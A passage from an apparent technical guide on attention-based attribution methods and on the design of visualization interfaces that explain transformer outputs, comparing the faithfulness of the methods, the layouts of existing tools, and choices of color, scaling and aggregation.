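| Attention × gradient, last layer | 0.287 | 0.127 |
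| Relevance × gradient, all layers | 0.265 | 0.194 |
| Attention × gradient, all layers | 0.212 | 0.318 |

(Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a neutral input to the real one. The last row is the method of Chefer and colleagues.)

Raw attention and rollout got the sign wrong almost as often as random scores. Raw attention found tokens whose removal lowered confidence, so the weights contain some information about importance, but the darkest token was little more reliable than chance. Gradients alone did no better. Only the methods that combined gradients with attention or relevance had violation rates below 0.3, and even the best of them highlighted a token with the wrong effect in about one case in five.

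Another experiment suggests that the sign of the gradient is part of the reason. For recurrent and convolutional networks on Yelp reviews, raw attention had a violation rate of 0.31. Multiplying it by the gradient lowered the rate to 0.02, but multiplying it by the gradient's absolute value lowered the rate only to 0.15.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the transformers were small by current standards and chose answers from a fixed list, and the test checks only one token per input. The measurement method is still useful because Liu and colleagues found that standard faithfulness tests barely detected the violations. A designer can run the same check on a few hundred of the product's answers.

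### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies don't produce a single ranking of the methods, partly because they test different things. Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues (2025), in *FrugalPrompt*, used GlobEnc and DecompX to shorten prompts by dropping the tokens with the lowest scores. When Llama-3 8B received only half of the tokens, the results were:

| Task | Full prompt | Half, chosen by GlobEnc | Half, chosen by DecompX |
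|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.949 | 0.921 | 0.868 |
| Question answering | 0.813 | 0.716 | 0.670 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 0.786 | 0.146 | 0.265 |

GlobEnc did better than DecompX on the first two tasks, even though DecompX takes more of the model into account. But the scores came from a separate BERT model with 110 million parameters, so they describe which words BERT used and can't explain Llama's answers.

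Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, which appeared in September, compare methods for ranking a model's internal components, such as heads and feed-forward blocks. Their benchmark uses pairs of prompts with different correct answers. The test keeps the k components that rank highest and gives all the others the values they had for the second prompt. It then measures m, the difference between the logits of the two answers:

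faithfulness(k) = (m(k) − m(0)) / (m(all) − m(0))

This value is 0 if the result is the same as with no components kept, and 1 if it matches the full model. The final score is the area under this value's curve as k grows.

Their method learns the ranking by gradient descent. At each training step it draws a random k, partly replaces the components outside the top k, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the original answer. On the benchmark's official leaderboard it scored 5.6 for faithfulness, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Faithfulness can exceed 1, so these scores aren't percentages. On the public test set it also beat AttnLRP, integrated gradients and a method that replaces one component at a time. The tests covered four models with up to 8 billion parameters and short tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions.

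The method ranks components over a whole dataset, not passages in one prompt, so it doesn't give an interface a ready-made heat map, but two of the findings are relevant to merged attention views. The method and the weaker gradient methods gave similar rankings for the attention heads but clearly different rankings for the feed-forward blocks, which no attention map shows. Rankings also transferred well between some tasks, such as from subtraction to addition, but how well they transferred depended on how similar the two tasks' rankings were. AT2's coefficients worked on several tasks without retraining, but a designer should test them on the product's own questions before relying on that.

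None of these studies compares AT2 with AttnLRP or with the method of Chefer and colleagues, so the evidence doesn't show which of the three is most faithful for passages in a prompt.

### Choosing a method

Sarpong and Commey point out that most attribution methods, including all those based on gradients, measure something related to the causal effect of changing the input but do not calculate that effect. The two match only under assumptions that papers rarely state, and the wording on the screen should reflect this. In the table below, a "run" is one pass of the text through the model, and the computation listed is in addition to generating the answer.

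| Method | Access needed | Cost per answer | Permitted claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | Attention weights | At most one run | "Averaged over all heads, most attention went to passage 3." |
| Vector length, GlobEnc | Attention weights and model parameters | At most one run, plus the calculation of lengths | "By this measure, the attention layers took most from the positions of passage 3." |
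| DecompX | All internal computations of a classifier | One run that carries a separate vector for each token | "By this method's rules, 'key' raised the score for 'singular' and 'cabinets' lowered it." |
| Gradient-weighted attention | Attention weights and gradients | One run and one backward pass | "Passage 1 has the highest estimated support for this answer." |
| AttnLRP | All internal computations | One run and one backward pass | "By this method's rules, passage 1 raised the score of this answer." |
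| AT2 | Attention weights, and about 64,000 runs for training | Less than half a run | "Passage 1 has the highest estimated influence on this sentence." |
| Ablation | The input and the probability of the answer | One run for each set of passages removed | "Without passage 1, the probability of this answer falls from 0.60 to 0.04." |

Ablation is the only method in the table that measures the effect the reader is likely to care about. It is also practical for a short list of sources. Five passages have only 32 possible combinations, which is the minimum number of runs ContextCite's method needs. Testing every combination would also reveal passages that state the same fact.

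A designer should drop attention and use ablation directly in these cases:

- The model is closed.
- The conclusion line contains an amount, such as "halves the probability". AT2's scores have no such unit.
- The reader wants to know why the model chose one answer over another, or which passages counted against it, and the team can't validate the signs of a gradient method.
- The model has many layers without attention matrices.
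- The product will explain fewer than about 2,000 answers before the model changes, so learning coefficients would cost more than it saves.
- A mistake would be costly, as with the clinician's risk score.

Attention is more useful when an open model answers many questions from long documents. With 200 sentences in the prompt, removing each one separately would take 200 runs per answer and would still miss sentences that repeat each other. The program can instead remove just the five sentences that AT2 scores highest, alone and in groups. The screen should report only the results of these removals. If removing all five barely changes the answer's probability, either AT2's shortlist missed something or the answer didn't depend on the documents. The program should test larger groups before the screen shows either conclusion.

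## Arranging overview and detail on one screen

A screen can easily fit a merged score and a few ablation results, but not the hundreds or thousands of attention patterns behind the score. A reader who doubts the result still needs some way to look at those patterns. Most attention displays follow a rule that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed in 1996: overview first, then zoom and filter, then details on demand. They differ in what they use as the overview, and that choice largely determines what a reader can conclude. Nearly all are for researchers, and only Transformer Explainer is for beginners.

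### From overlapping lines to a grid of miniatures

In 2017, Llion Jones built a display that overlays the attention heads of one layer. BertViz, the viewer presented in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, includes a version of it. The text appears in two columns, and lines run from each token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right. Each line's color shows its head, and its heaviness shows the attention weight. The reader first sees many lines together and can reduce them by selecting a token or switching heads off.

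The bundle of lines soon becomes unreadable. A layer of BERT-base has 12 heads, so the five tokens of "the key to the cabinets" can produce 12 × 5² = 300 lines, and a 50-token paragraph can produce 30,000. The display works best for one link in one head. In a GPT-2 example that begins "The doctor asked the nurse a question," one head attends strongly from "She" to "nurse", but from "He" it attends more to "doctor". A reader can conclude that this head treats the two pronouns differently, but would need an ablation to test whether it causes the model to write biased text.

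BertViz also has an overview of the whole model, a grid with a row for each layer and a column for each head. Each cell shows a miniature of the head's attention pattern, which users can click to enlarge it and see the words. Repeating the same small chart, a technique called small multiples, makes differences easier to spot. For example, a user who wants to know how BERT compares two sentences can look for the cross-hatch shape of heads that connect them.

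The grid shows that a certain shape occurs in certain heads, but users have to click a head to see which words it connects. Every head gets the same space, whether or not it affects the answer. The grid also scales badly. BERT-base needs 144 cells, while OLMo-2-32B needs 2,560, in 64 rows of 40. On a screen 1,080 pixels high, each row would be about 17 pixels high, so with a 1,000-token prompt, each pixel of height would cover roughly 59 tokens.

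### Coloring the grid by importance

A grid is easier to read if each head is a single mark instead of a miniature. In Dodrio, by Wang and colleagues, each head is a circle. Red means the head's attention aligns more with the meaning of the words, blue means it aligns more with grammar, and a darker color means stronger alignment. The circle's size shows the head's importance. When the user selects a head, Dodrio shows a graph of the sentence with arrows for the attention weights, next to a diagram of the sentence's grammatical structure.

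"Importance" needs a definition on the screen because it can mean different things. In Dodrio, it reflects how strongly a head concentrates its attention on average, which doesn't measure the head's effect on the answer. In DistilBERT, all the heads scored close to 1, so their circles were the same size and users couldn't rank them from the overview. Such a measure can also give a high score to a head that sends nearly all of its attention to a sink.

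*Visual Analytics for Generative Transformer Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) instead colors each cell by how much the head matters for the model's prediction. Clicking a cell shows the head's attention as shading on the text, and clicking a word selects the row of weights for that word. In an English-to-Chinese translation model with 6 layers of 8 heads, only a few heads stood out. When GPT-2 Large answered multiple-choice questions, three of the five most important heads were in the first layer. Such a grid gives a reader somewhere to start, but the evidence that it helps is limited to three case studies, with no user test.

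*T3-Vis* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2021), an older tool built for people who train models, lets the user switch the grid between importance scores and attention patterns, and between an average over the whole dataset and a single example. The user can also remove a head to see what happens to the selected example. It is the only layout in this comparison that lets a reader test a head's effect from the overview. The earlier cautions about ablating heads still apply, since a backup head may take over.

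Twenty researchers in language processing watched a demonstration of T3-Vis. Most of the positive comments were about its display of attention, especially on long documents, where participants thought shaded text worked better than lines between tokens. The participants didn't use the tool themselves, so these are first impressions.

#### Selecting heads automatically

An importance score also lets the program choose which heads to show, which saves space but can bias what the reader finds. In one T3-Vis case study, researchers examined a summarization model's heads in order of importance. They noticed that in the important heads, words often attended to other occurrences of the same word, such as from one "victim" to another. The pattern appeared in other models too, but the researchers would have needed to look at some unimportant heads as well to tell whether it is specific to important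 heads or common to all heads.

A ranking based on averages can also leave out the head that matters most for the current answer. Suppose removing a head lowers the probability of the answer by 0.01 on average over 1,000 examples, but by 0.40 in the example on the screen. The dataset ranking would put this head near the bottom. A screen that explains one answer should therefore rank heads by their effect on that answer.

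The screen should state how much its selection of attention heads leaves out. If ten heads account for 35% of a merged score, a screen that shows only those ten omits the other 65%. Readers may notice if the selection is unusual when the other heads stay in the grid as faint cells and a random few appear among the suggested examples.

### Grouping similar heads

Grouping heads with similar patterns also saves space. *SANVis* (Park, Na and colleagues, 2019) does this for a model that translates English into French. Its overview repeats the sentence in a column for each layer and draws bands between the words of neighboring layers. The width of a band shows the average attention weight over all heads in the layer. Small bars next to each word show how much attention it received from each head, so a reader can see whether a wide band comes from most of the heads or only one. Moving the mouse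 over a bar opens that head's heat map.

Park and colleagues interpret a strong band from "planet" to the words of "on the planet" as a sign that much of the information in "planet" goes into encoding the phrase. But the band is an average of attention weights, and no such average can establish this on its own.

To group the heads in a layer, the program represents each head as a list of all the weights in its attention matrix, followed by the total weight on earlier words, on later words and on the same word. It then merges the heads with the closest lists, step by step. Each group appears as a single combined heat map labeled with its head numbers. The user sets how far apart two heads can be and still share a group.

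This setting can decide whether the reader sees an exception. Suppose three heads at "cabinets" have these weights for the two nouns (the numbers are invented, and the rest of each head's attention goes elsewhere):

| | key | cabinets |
|---|---|---|
| **Head 1** | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| **Head 2** | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| **Head 3** | 0.10 | 0.80 |

If we compare only these two weights for simplicity, heads 1 and 2 are √(0.10² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.14 apart, while head 3 is 0.99 from head 1 and 0.85 from head 2. With a cutoff of 0.5, the program forms two groups, with averages of [0.75, 0.15] and [0.10, 0.80]. With a cutoff of 1, it forms one group with an average of [0.53, 0.37]. The screen then shows moderately more weight on "key" than on "cabinets", which hides that head 3 puts most of its weight on "cabinets".

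The screen should show how many heads each group contains and link to the head that differs most from the group's average. It should describe each group only by its attention pattern, since heads with similar patterns can push the answer in opposite directions.

Clicking a head's heat map in SANVis opens a view based on many sentences. The view groups the words that attend and the words that receive attention, and shows which groups match. For one head, auxiliary verbs such as "is" and "are" matched nouns such as "world" and "life". Like HeadVis, the view helps an expert check whether a pattern in one sentence is typical of the head.

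### An overview of many sentences

The overview in AttentionViz, by Yeh and colleagues, combines many inputs, whereas all the earlier ones can describe a single input. It shows a grid of 144 scatter plots, one for each head, and each plot contains about 10,000 points from 200 sentences. Every token appears as two points, one for its query and one for its key. The program places the points so that a query tends to be close to the keys it attends to. Clicking a plot opens that head, and clicking a point opens the token's sentence.

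The shape of a plot can reveal a general pattern. For example, several heads in the third layer of BERT form spirals. When Yeh and colleagues colored the points of one such head by their position in the sentence, the positions ran in order along the spiral. The sentence view then showed that tokens in this head attend to the next token. A reader can conclude how the head usually behaves in these 200 sentences, which wouldn't be possible from a display of only one sentence.

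The distance between two individual points is weaker evidence of the attention between them. Across BERT's heads, the average rank correlation between distance and the score that determines attention was −0.938, where −1 would mean that closer pairs always have higher scores. For GPT-2 it was −0.792. Flattening the vectors into two or three dimensions distorts the distances further. Two neighboring points may have little attention between them, so the reader has to open the sentence to check.

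Designers may also have to leave out many attention links, as AttentionViz does. On the scatter plot, it draws only the two strongest links from each token. For images, it can draw just the strongest link or all links with a weight above 0.1. Yeh and colleagues tried drawing every link, but the results were often "overcrowded, inscrutable". A cutoff like this makes the picture readable but makes weak links look absent, so the caption should state the cutoff. The caption should also say when the first token is hidden, because hiding it rescales the remaining weights.

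Linked selection connects the views, so choosing something in one highlights it in the others. When a user selects a token, its links appear both on the scatter plot and in the sentence. Changing the color scheme also updates both the grid and the single head. Without this coordination, users have to find the same token again in each view and may compare the wrong ones. The 2019 version of BertViz had three separate views, with a unified interface left for future work.

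### Revealing detail in stages

Transformer Explainer, by Cho and colleagues, first shows the path of text through GPT-2. The prompt enters on the left, bands carry its tokens through attention and the feed-forward network, and a list of possible next words appears on the right. The user sees only one head in one layer at a time. Clicking the attention step enlarges it, fades the rest of the model, and then shows how the scores become weights. This design, called progressive disclosure, shows the overall structure first and the mathematics only on request.

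A reader can use the display to learn how a transformer works, such as the order of its steps, and to see the real weights of the selected head. But it doesn't show which words the prediction depended on or what the other heads did. The bands may even mislead the reader, because their width shows the size of the vectors, not how much information they carry.

The tool reached this form after two revisions, each of which fixed a problem in the previous version. The first release showed only the first head of the first layer, with visual hints that there were more. This kept the screen simple but left out what learners were supposed to understand. Three instructors, two of them coauthors of the paper, pointed out that multiple heads and layers remained abstract because learners couldn't explore them or compare their patterns.

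Cho and colleagues then added buttons for moving between layers and heads, and drew the heads as a stack of cards. In a preliminary test, 74% of 145 participants preferred this version to a blog post. But its ratings for ease of use could have been higher, and some participants did not know "what to look at first". In the second revision, they added a card that explains the model step by step and highlights the matching part of the screen. In the later trial, participants rated this guide as the most useful feature, and complaints about where to look had almost disappeared.

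The stack of cards shows that there are many heads, but users still have to remember one pattern while they look at the next. A participant in the later trial asked, "Do some heads agree on key words, or do they specialize and work independently?" Flipping through 144 heads is a poor way to answer that. A count of how many heads attend mostly to each word would directly show whether some heads agree on key words.

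With progressive disclosure, some readers will never open the second stage, which matters more for an explanation than for a lesson. Anything that would change their conclusion therefore has to be in the first stage. The opening screen should show when the heads disagree or when most of the attention went to a sink, but the softmax formula can go in the second stage.

### Time as a third axis

Diffusion models add a time dimension to heads and layers. They create an image from random noise over a series of steps, and at each step, attention links regions of the image to words in the prompt. Xiao and Legrady (2026), in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, built an interface for examining this process over 30 steps in Stable Diffusion v1.5. To make room for the steps, they first merge all heads and layers into one map per word and step.

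The user first sees a timeline with two main measures. One is entropy, which shows how widely a word's attention is spread over the image:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the word's attention in region i. If all of it falls on one region, H is 0. If four regions share it equally, H is log 4 ≈ 1.39. The other measure shows how much the maps change from one step to the next. Entropy does not capture this change when a concentrated patch of attention moves elsewhere.

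A slider selects a step, and four small pictures show where the attention of two words falls then. For "bird" and "branch", the pictures are a map for each word, the overlap of the two maps and their difference. If a region has a value of 0.6 for "bird" and 0.2 for "branch", the overlap is the smaller value, 0.2, and the difference is 0.4 in favor of "bird". Readers need the entropy timeline to find when attention changed and the pictures to see where it went.

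A reader can conclude that the attention for "bird" settled in a certain region at a certain step. The interface can't show which heads were responsible, because it merges them first, or that the word caused the bird to appear there. Xiao and Legrady expected some people to misread the maps this way, so their instructions described the maps as summaries of attention.

Eight people with backgrounds in machine learning, visualization or image generation tried the interface. Their median ratings were at least 4 out of 5 for the timeline, the bar that divides it into phases, and the questionnaire item about understanding the process. Most participants also identified the four phases for the bird prompt, but this is weak evidence of insight because the software divides every timeline into four named phases. Since all the participants had technical experience, the pilot can't show whether non-specialists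 would understand the display.

It did uncover practical problems. Participants asked for clearer names for the phases, a stronger visual link between the slider and the maps, and short automatic summaries. One reported that the interface could load the wrong picture when the right one was missing. Xiao and Legrady fixed this, but any screen with linked views can fail the same way, and the reader may not notice. Each panel should therefore carry its own label, such as "bird, step 12", and stay empty if its data are missing.

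In their 2000 guidelines for interfaces with multiple views, Baldonado, Woodruff and Kuchinsky advise designers to use as few views as possible, keep them consistent, and make the relationships between them obvious. If passage 1 is blue in one panel, for example, it should be blue in all of them.

#### Fixed examples or free exploration

Xiao and Legrady prepared all the images and maps in advance, so everyone in the pilot saw the same examples without delays but could not change the prompts. Transformer Explainer runs a live model, so learners can type their own text and immediately see how the prediction changes. This suits learners, who need to try many inputs.

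If someone checking an answer edits the prompt, the model may write a new answer, and the attention on the screen then no longer explains the old one. The designer can keep the original answer and its explanation fixed and open any edited version in a separate panel labeled as a new run.

The layouts compare as follows:

| Layout | First view | After a click | Conclusion it supports | Conclusion it does not support |
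|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping lines | All heads of one layer | Fewer heads, or one token's links | "This head links these two tokens." | "The heads agree." |
| BertViz grid | A miniature of every head | One head with its words | "This shape occurs in these heads." | "These heads matter most." |
| Dodrio | Circles for all heads | One head's links in a sentence | "This head's attention follows grammar here." | "The largest head decided the answer." |
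| 2023 tool and T3-Vis | A grid colored by importance | One head's attention on the text | "By this measure, these heads matter most." | "The faint heads have no effect." |
| SANVis | Average attention between layers | A group of heads or one head | "These heads attend alike here." | "These heads do the same job." |
| AttentionViz | A plot of many sentences for every head | One head, then one sentence | "This head usually attends to the next token in the sample." | "These neighboring points are linked." |
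| Transformer Explainer | The path from prompt to next word | The calculation in one head | "This is how the model computes attention." | "This word caused the prediction." |
| Diffusion interface | A timeline of merged attention | Maps for one step | "This word's attention moved here at step 12." | "This word put the object here." |

### A three-level screen

Several parts of these layouts can be reused in a screen that starts with an answer a non-specialist could use, which none of the layouts does. The design below is for someone who wants to know which passages a sentence in the model's answer depended on. Its three levels show the merged result, a few groups of heads, and single heads. This combination is untested, so a team would have to try it with its own users.

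#### Level 1: the merged result

The opening screen shows the answer with one sentence selected, the passages next to it, and the conclusion. In the three-passage example from the previous section, the conclusion names passage 1 because removing it lowered the probability of the answer most. The merged attention score only helps the program choose which passages to test.

Below the conclusion, one line shows whether the heads agree, with a button that opens the groups. If no removal test reaches the threshold in the specification, the screen displays that result and the groups stay closed. Without these measures, a reader might mistake the largest group for a finding, even though no test supported it.

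#### Level 2: groups of heads and their agreement

The second level sorts the heads by where they attend while the model writes the selected sentence. A head belongs to a passage's group if more than half of its attention goes to that passage. If more than half goes to text outside the passages, such as the question or the first token, the head belongs to a separate group for that text. All other heads go into a mixed group. Unlike clustering, this rule can be explained in one sentence on the screen, and every head has a visible place.

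Here is an example for a model with 1,024 heads, with invented numbers. The last column shows how much each group counts in the merged score, using coefficients like those in AT2:

| Group | Heads | Share of total coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly passage 1 | 96 | 0.52 |
| Mostly passage 2 | 14 | 0.03 |
| Mostly passage 3 | 120 | 0.21 |
| Mostly outside the passages | 690 | 0.09 |
| Mixed | 104 | 0.15 |

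A simple vote would favor passage 3, because 120 of the 230 heads that favor one passage attend mostly to it. Weighted by their coefficients, however, the heads for passage 1 make up

0.52 / (0.52 + 0.03 + 0.21) ≈ 68%

of the total for those 230 heads. The line on the first level could read: "More heads attended mostly to passage 3, but the heads with the most estimated influence attended mostly to passage 1." Reporting only one of the two figures would hide either the disagreement or the reason for the ranking.

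Coefficients can be negative, so the program sums their absolute values and marks the groups that contain negative ones. If the groups and the removal test identify different passages, the removal test takes precedence. The screen should still show the conflict, because it may mean that two passages contain the same fact or that the coefficients don't suit this kind of question.

#### Level 3: single heads

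Opening a group shows three heads: the one with the largest coefficient, the one whose pattern differs most from the group's average, and one chosen at random. The last two keep the reader from seeing only the heads that best fit the explanation. A link leads to the full list.

When the reader selects a head, the screen shades the text by that head's original attention weights. A line above the text gives the layer and head number and the share of attention that went outside the passages. A small grid marks the head's place among all 1,024 heads. The screen doesn't label the head's role, and it describes the head's effect only if an ablation has tested it.

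#### How the levels stay connected

Each level opens below the one before it, so the conclusion stays in view. Selecting another sentence updates all three levels, because every sentence has its own scores. Pointing at a passage highlights it in the text, its group and the open head. Every panel also shows the number of the selected sentence, so readers can see if one fails to update.

Most readers will probably stay on the first level, but a reviewer investigating a wrong answer might need all three. For a closed model that returns probabilities, the interface can show only the first level, without the line about agreement.

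## Drawing the merged score on text and images

On the three-level screen, the program has to make each score visible. It can shade the background of a word, make the word darker or lighter, draw a bar, or sort the passages into a ranked list. On an image, it can lay a translucent color over the patches. People read some of these marks more accurately than others, and some make the text harder to read.

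### Five medical experts and three kinds of mark

*User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025) compared background color, text brightness and bars in a real task. Users of Epistemonikos, a nonprofit platform for medical evidence, sort research articles by study type, such as systematic review or randomized trial. Carvallo and colleagues trained a transformer called XLNet on about 400,000 of these articles, and it reached an F1 score of 0.97. A browser extension displayed the predicted type, its probability and the abstract, and marked each word of the abstract by its attention weight in the last layer, averaged over the heads.

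Five medical experts from different specialties each labeled 200 articles. The abstract appeared as plain text, with darker backgrounds behind words that received more attention, with those words in darker type, or with a horizontal bar under each word. After each article, the experts rated from 1 to 5 how helpful the highlighted words and the predicted probability had been. These are the mean ratings for the words:

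| Article type | Background color | Text brightness | Bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic reviews | 2.58 | – | 1.75 |
| Broad syntheses | 2.32 | 2.12 | 1.57 |
| Randomized trials | – | 2.34 | 1.62 |
| Non-randomized trials | 2.09 | 2.03 | 1.63 |

(The paper shows the missing means only in a chart.)

Bars did worst throughout, but none of the marks did well. The predicted probability averaged above 4 for every article type, with no significant difference between the kinds of mark. A designer with room for only one should probably show the probability rather than the marks, at least for a model this accurate.

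The experts also filled in the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire. Lower scores are better, except for performance:

| | Plain text | Background color | Text brightness | Bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 46.1 | 37.2 | 49.1 | 48.5 |
| Physical demand | 25.3 | 24.4 | 35.1 | 35.4 |
| Time pressure | 44.2 | 36.5 | 49.4 | 52.5 |
| Performance | 61.6 | 55.3 | 50.6 | 59.1 |
| Effort | 49.7 | 42.4 | 54.3 | 56.5 |
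| Frustration | 27.8 | 30.3 | 43.3 | 49.4 |

Background color had the lowest scores for all three kinds of demand and for effort. Plain text caused the least frustration, and the experts thought they performed best with it, perhaps because they already knew the ordinary Epistemonikos page. The standard deviations range from 11 to 31, so most of these gaps are small compared with the spread of the answers.

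Five participants can show that a design may irritate its users, as the bars seem to have done, but not how common a preference is among doctors. The study has 1,000 sets of ratings, but one expert who hated bars would account for a fifth of them, and the paper describes no adjustment for repeated ratings by the same person. Its significance tests are therefore weak evidence. Even large experiments on reading charts can hide differences between people if they report only averages, a problem that *The Risks of Ranking* (2022) raises.

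The low ratings may also have little to do with the drawing, since averages over heads can be unreliable and no mark can make a bad score helpful. The paper doesn't report whether the marks helped the experts classify articles correctly. It also doesn't report what the experts chose in a second phase, when they could pick their favorite mark or switch it off.

### Is length really better than color?

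The result seems to contradict a well-known rule of chart design. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) describes how William Cleveland and Robert McGill ranked visual marks by how accurately people read values from them. Position along a common axis came first, followed by position on unaligned axes, length, angle and area, with color last.

A recent experiment again found that people read values more accurately from length than from color. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*, showed 105 people single marks without axes or labels and asked them to estimate each value as a percentage. The typical error, converted from the paper's logarithmic scale, was about 11 percentage points for length, 15 for color saturation and 21 for lightness. Random answers would have been off by about 27. The frame around each picture gave people something to compare a line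 with, which may have made length easier to judge.

Carvallo and colleagues asked how helpful the marks were for sorting articles, a task in which an expert needs to find the relevant words, not estimate their scores. When Lee and colleagues flashed a group of marks for a tenth of a second, people were only moderately good at noticing one with a different length.

The number of marks matters too. The classic ranking of visual channels comes from comparing two values at a time, as McColeman, Yang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Rethinking the Ranks of Visual Channels*. They showed people two, four or eight values for less than a second and had them redraw the values from memory. The ranking did not hold, and the number of values affected performance far more than the type of mark. A 200-word abstract with a bar under every word has 200 marks, and the bars don't share a baseline, so they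 lose one of the main advantages of a bar chart.

A screen can show location with color and quantity with bars. For the three-passage example, a ranked list could show the answer's probability without each passage (0.04, 0.50 and 0.55) as bars that start from the same line. One mark could show the original probability at 0.60, and another the halving threshold at 0.30. Only the bar for passage 1 would end below the threshold, so the text would need only a pale background behind that passage.

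### What else changes how people read a shade

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, gave 50 laypeople 150 short reviews with words shaded in red and asked how important a given word had been to the model. The scores were random, so participants should have relied only on the shading. But they also gave higher ratings to longer words, up to about eight letters, and to words with a strongly positive or negative meaning. They judged shades relative to one another, so a word seemed less important when others in the sentence were darker. Some mistook very light shading for no shading. One participant gave a faintly shaded period the lowest rating because "the symbol has no color code around it at all".

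In a later test with 60 people, Schuff and colleagues replaced the shading with bars in a separate strip, all with the same width and a fixed range from 0 to 1. This removed the effect of word length, but people still judged the words relative to one another, even though the fixed range was meant to help prevent this.

### Scaling and cutoffs

Before the program can pick a shade, it has to decide which score gets the darkest one. Suppose four passages have merged attention scores of 0.04, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01, and the other 0.90 of the attention went to the question and the first token. The table shows how strong each shade would be under four rules, where 100% is the darkest. (All the numbers are invented.)

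| Passage | Score | Fixed scale, 0 to 1 | Fixed scale, 0 to 0.40 | Divided by the maximum | Stretched from minimum to maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 4% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.02 | 2% | 5% | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 0.03 | 3% | 8% | 75% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1% | 3% | 25% | 0% |

Dividing by the maximum gives passage 1 the darkest shade, as if it had received 0.80 of the attention. A reader would conclude that the model relied heavily on it. Stretching the scores also makes passage 4 look as if it received no attention. On either fixed scale, the passages stay almost white, which correctly shows that the pattern is weak.

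The scale from 0 to 0.40 assumes that 0.40 is the highest passage score in a large set of test answers. Similarly, in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) divided all scores by 0.405, the highest in their data. This used the full range of colors and kept the sentences comparable. They also warned readers that the rescaled colors in one of their charts exaggerate tiny differences.

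On a fixed scale, people may take a pale shade for no shade at all. The screen can therefore print the total next to the text: "The four passages together received 10% of the attention." Dividing by the maximum is acceptable if the reader only wants to know which passage ranks first and the legend states that shades can't be compared between answers. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes a slider that lets developers adjust color strength. Such a slider is risky for non-specialists, who could turn it up until a pattern appears.

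Cutoffs can create a similar problem. A rule that highlights the top two passages would pick passages 1 and 3 here, however low their scores. A fixed cutoff of 0.10 would highlight no passages. A cutoff of 0.025 would highlight passage 3 but not passage 2, although their scores differ by only 0.01. The designer should therefore set the cutoff before seeing the answer and check it against removal tests on other answers.

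Above the cutoff, two or three distinct shades are probably enough. Lee and colleagues found that the smallest difference in saturation people can notice grows steadily with saturation, so two strong shades must differ more than two weak ones to be told apart. They also found that changes in lightness made saturation harder to judge, so it would be a mistake to use saturation for influence and lightness for another value, such as confidence, in the same patch of color.

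### From word fragments to passages

When a model splits a word, such as "spending" into "sp" and "ending" in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023), the fragments should share one shade. The program should add the weights the fragments receive, so if "cabinet" receives 0.10 and "s" receives 0.05, "cabinets" receives 0.15. For attention from a split word to other words, the program should average the two fragments' rows instead, because each row sums to 1 and adding them would give a total of 2.

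For sentences and passages, the choice between adding and averaging can change the ranking. Suppose passage A has ten tokens with a score of 0.03 each, and passage B has four tokens with 0.06 each:

Sum: A = 0.30, B = 0.24
Average: A = 0.03, B = 0.06

Tenney and colleagues add the scores in a passage, while *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages them. The sum is useful for showing how much of the score a whole passage received, but it favors long passages. The average favors short ones, and a single irrelevant sentence can lower it. *More Than Words* (2021) describes removing whole sentences and measuring the effect directly, which avoids choosing between a sum and an average and takes far fewer tests than removing single tokens.

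Even when the score is sound, a long passage covers more of the screen with color and may look more important than it is. Tenney and colleagues expected this bias but saw little sign of it in their examples. The ranked list avoids this bias because every passage gets one bar.

Jacovi and colleagues asked 100 laypeople how important a shaded word, such as "York", was to a model. The shade of the word next to it changed their answers, and the direction of the change depended partly on whether the two words formed a phrase, like "New York". The researchers question whether explanations should show scores for single words at all.

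Whole sentences can be too coarse, though. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) removes parts of a text to score them and lets users decide what counts as a part. In one example, GPT-4o mini advised a customer who disliked raw meat not to go to a restaurant that served only steak tartare. The sentence scores identified the right two sentences but didn't show whether the model had taken into account that tartare was the only dish. Splitting the sentences into phrases such as "signature and only dish" made this clear and raised a faithfulness score from 0.77 to 0.96.

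Four experts later compared these hand-grouped explanations with those from two automatic methods and chose the hand-grouped ones 64% of the time. But among the tool's ten users, the non-specialists rated its ease of use 3.0 out of 7, while those with machine learning experience rated it 5.0. A product for non-specialists should probably show passages first, let users expand them into sentences and then phrases, and do the grouping automatically.

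Shading can't show some reasons, whatever the size of the shaded area. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, asked 166 people to compare shaded words with written reasons for why a system had marked a product review as fake. One written reason was that the reviewer had bought the same item as a Christmas gift for a daughter and a birthday gift for a son. Shading could mark both sentences in the review, but it couldn't show that they contradict each other.

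Satisfaction averaged 1.33 and mental effort 0.83 on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favor the written reasons. Naveed and colleagues say this result applies only to tasks like theirs, because real and fake reviews use much the same words. Their example of a shaded review also lacks capitals and punctuation, which probably made it harder to read. More importantly, a language model wrote the reasons to sound plausible by matching how people judge reviews, so high ratings don't show that the classifier used those reasons.

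### Negative influence and color blindness

Plain attention scores need only one color, running from white to dark. Methods that give signed scores need two, with white at zero. Both colors must use the same scale. In the earlier example, "key" raised the score for "singular" by 1.2 and "cabinets" lowered it by 0.5. If the program scales positive and negative scores separately, dividing each group by its own maximum size, both words get the darkest shade and seem to cancel out.

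Grouping scores by sentence can hide negative influence. If one phrase in a sentence scores +0.4 and another scores −0.4, the total is 0 and the sentence stays white, just like a sentence that had no effect. The screen could show the positive and negative totals separately or mark the sentence as mixed.

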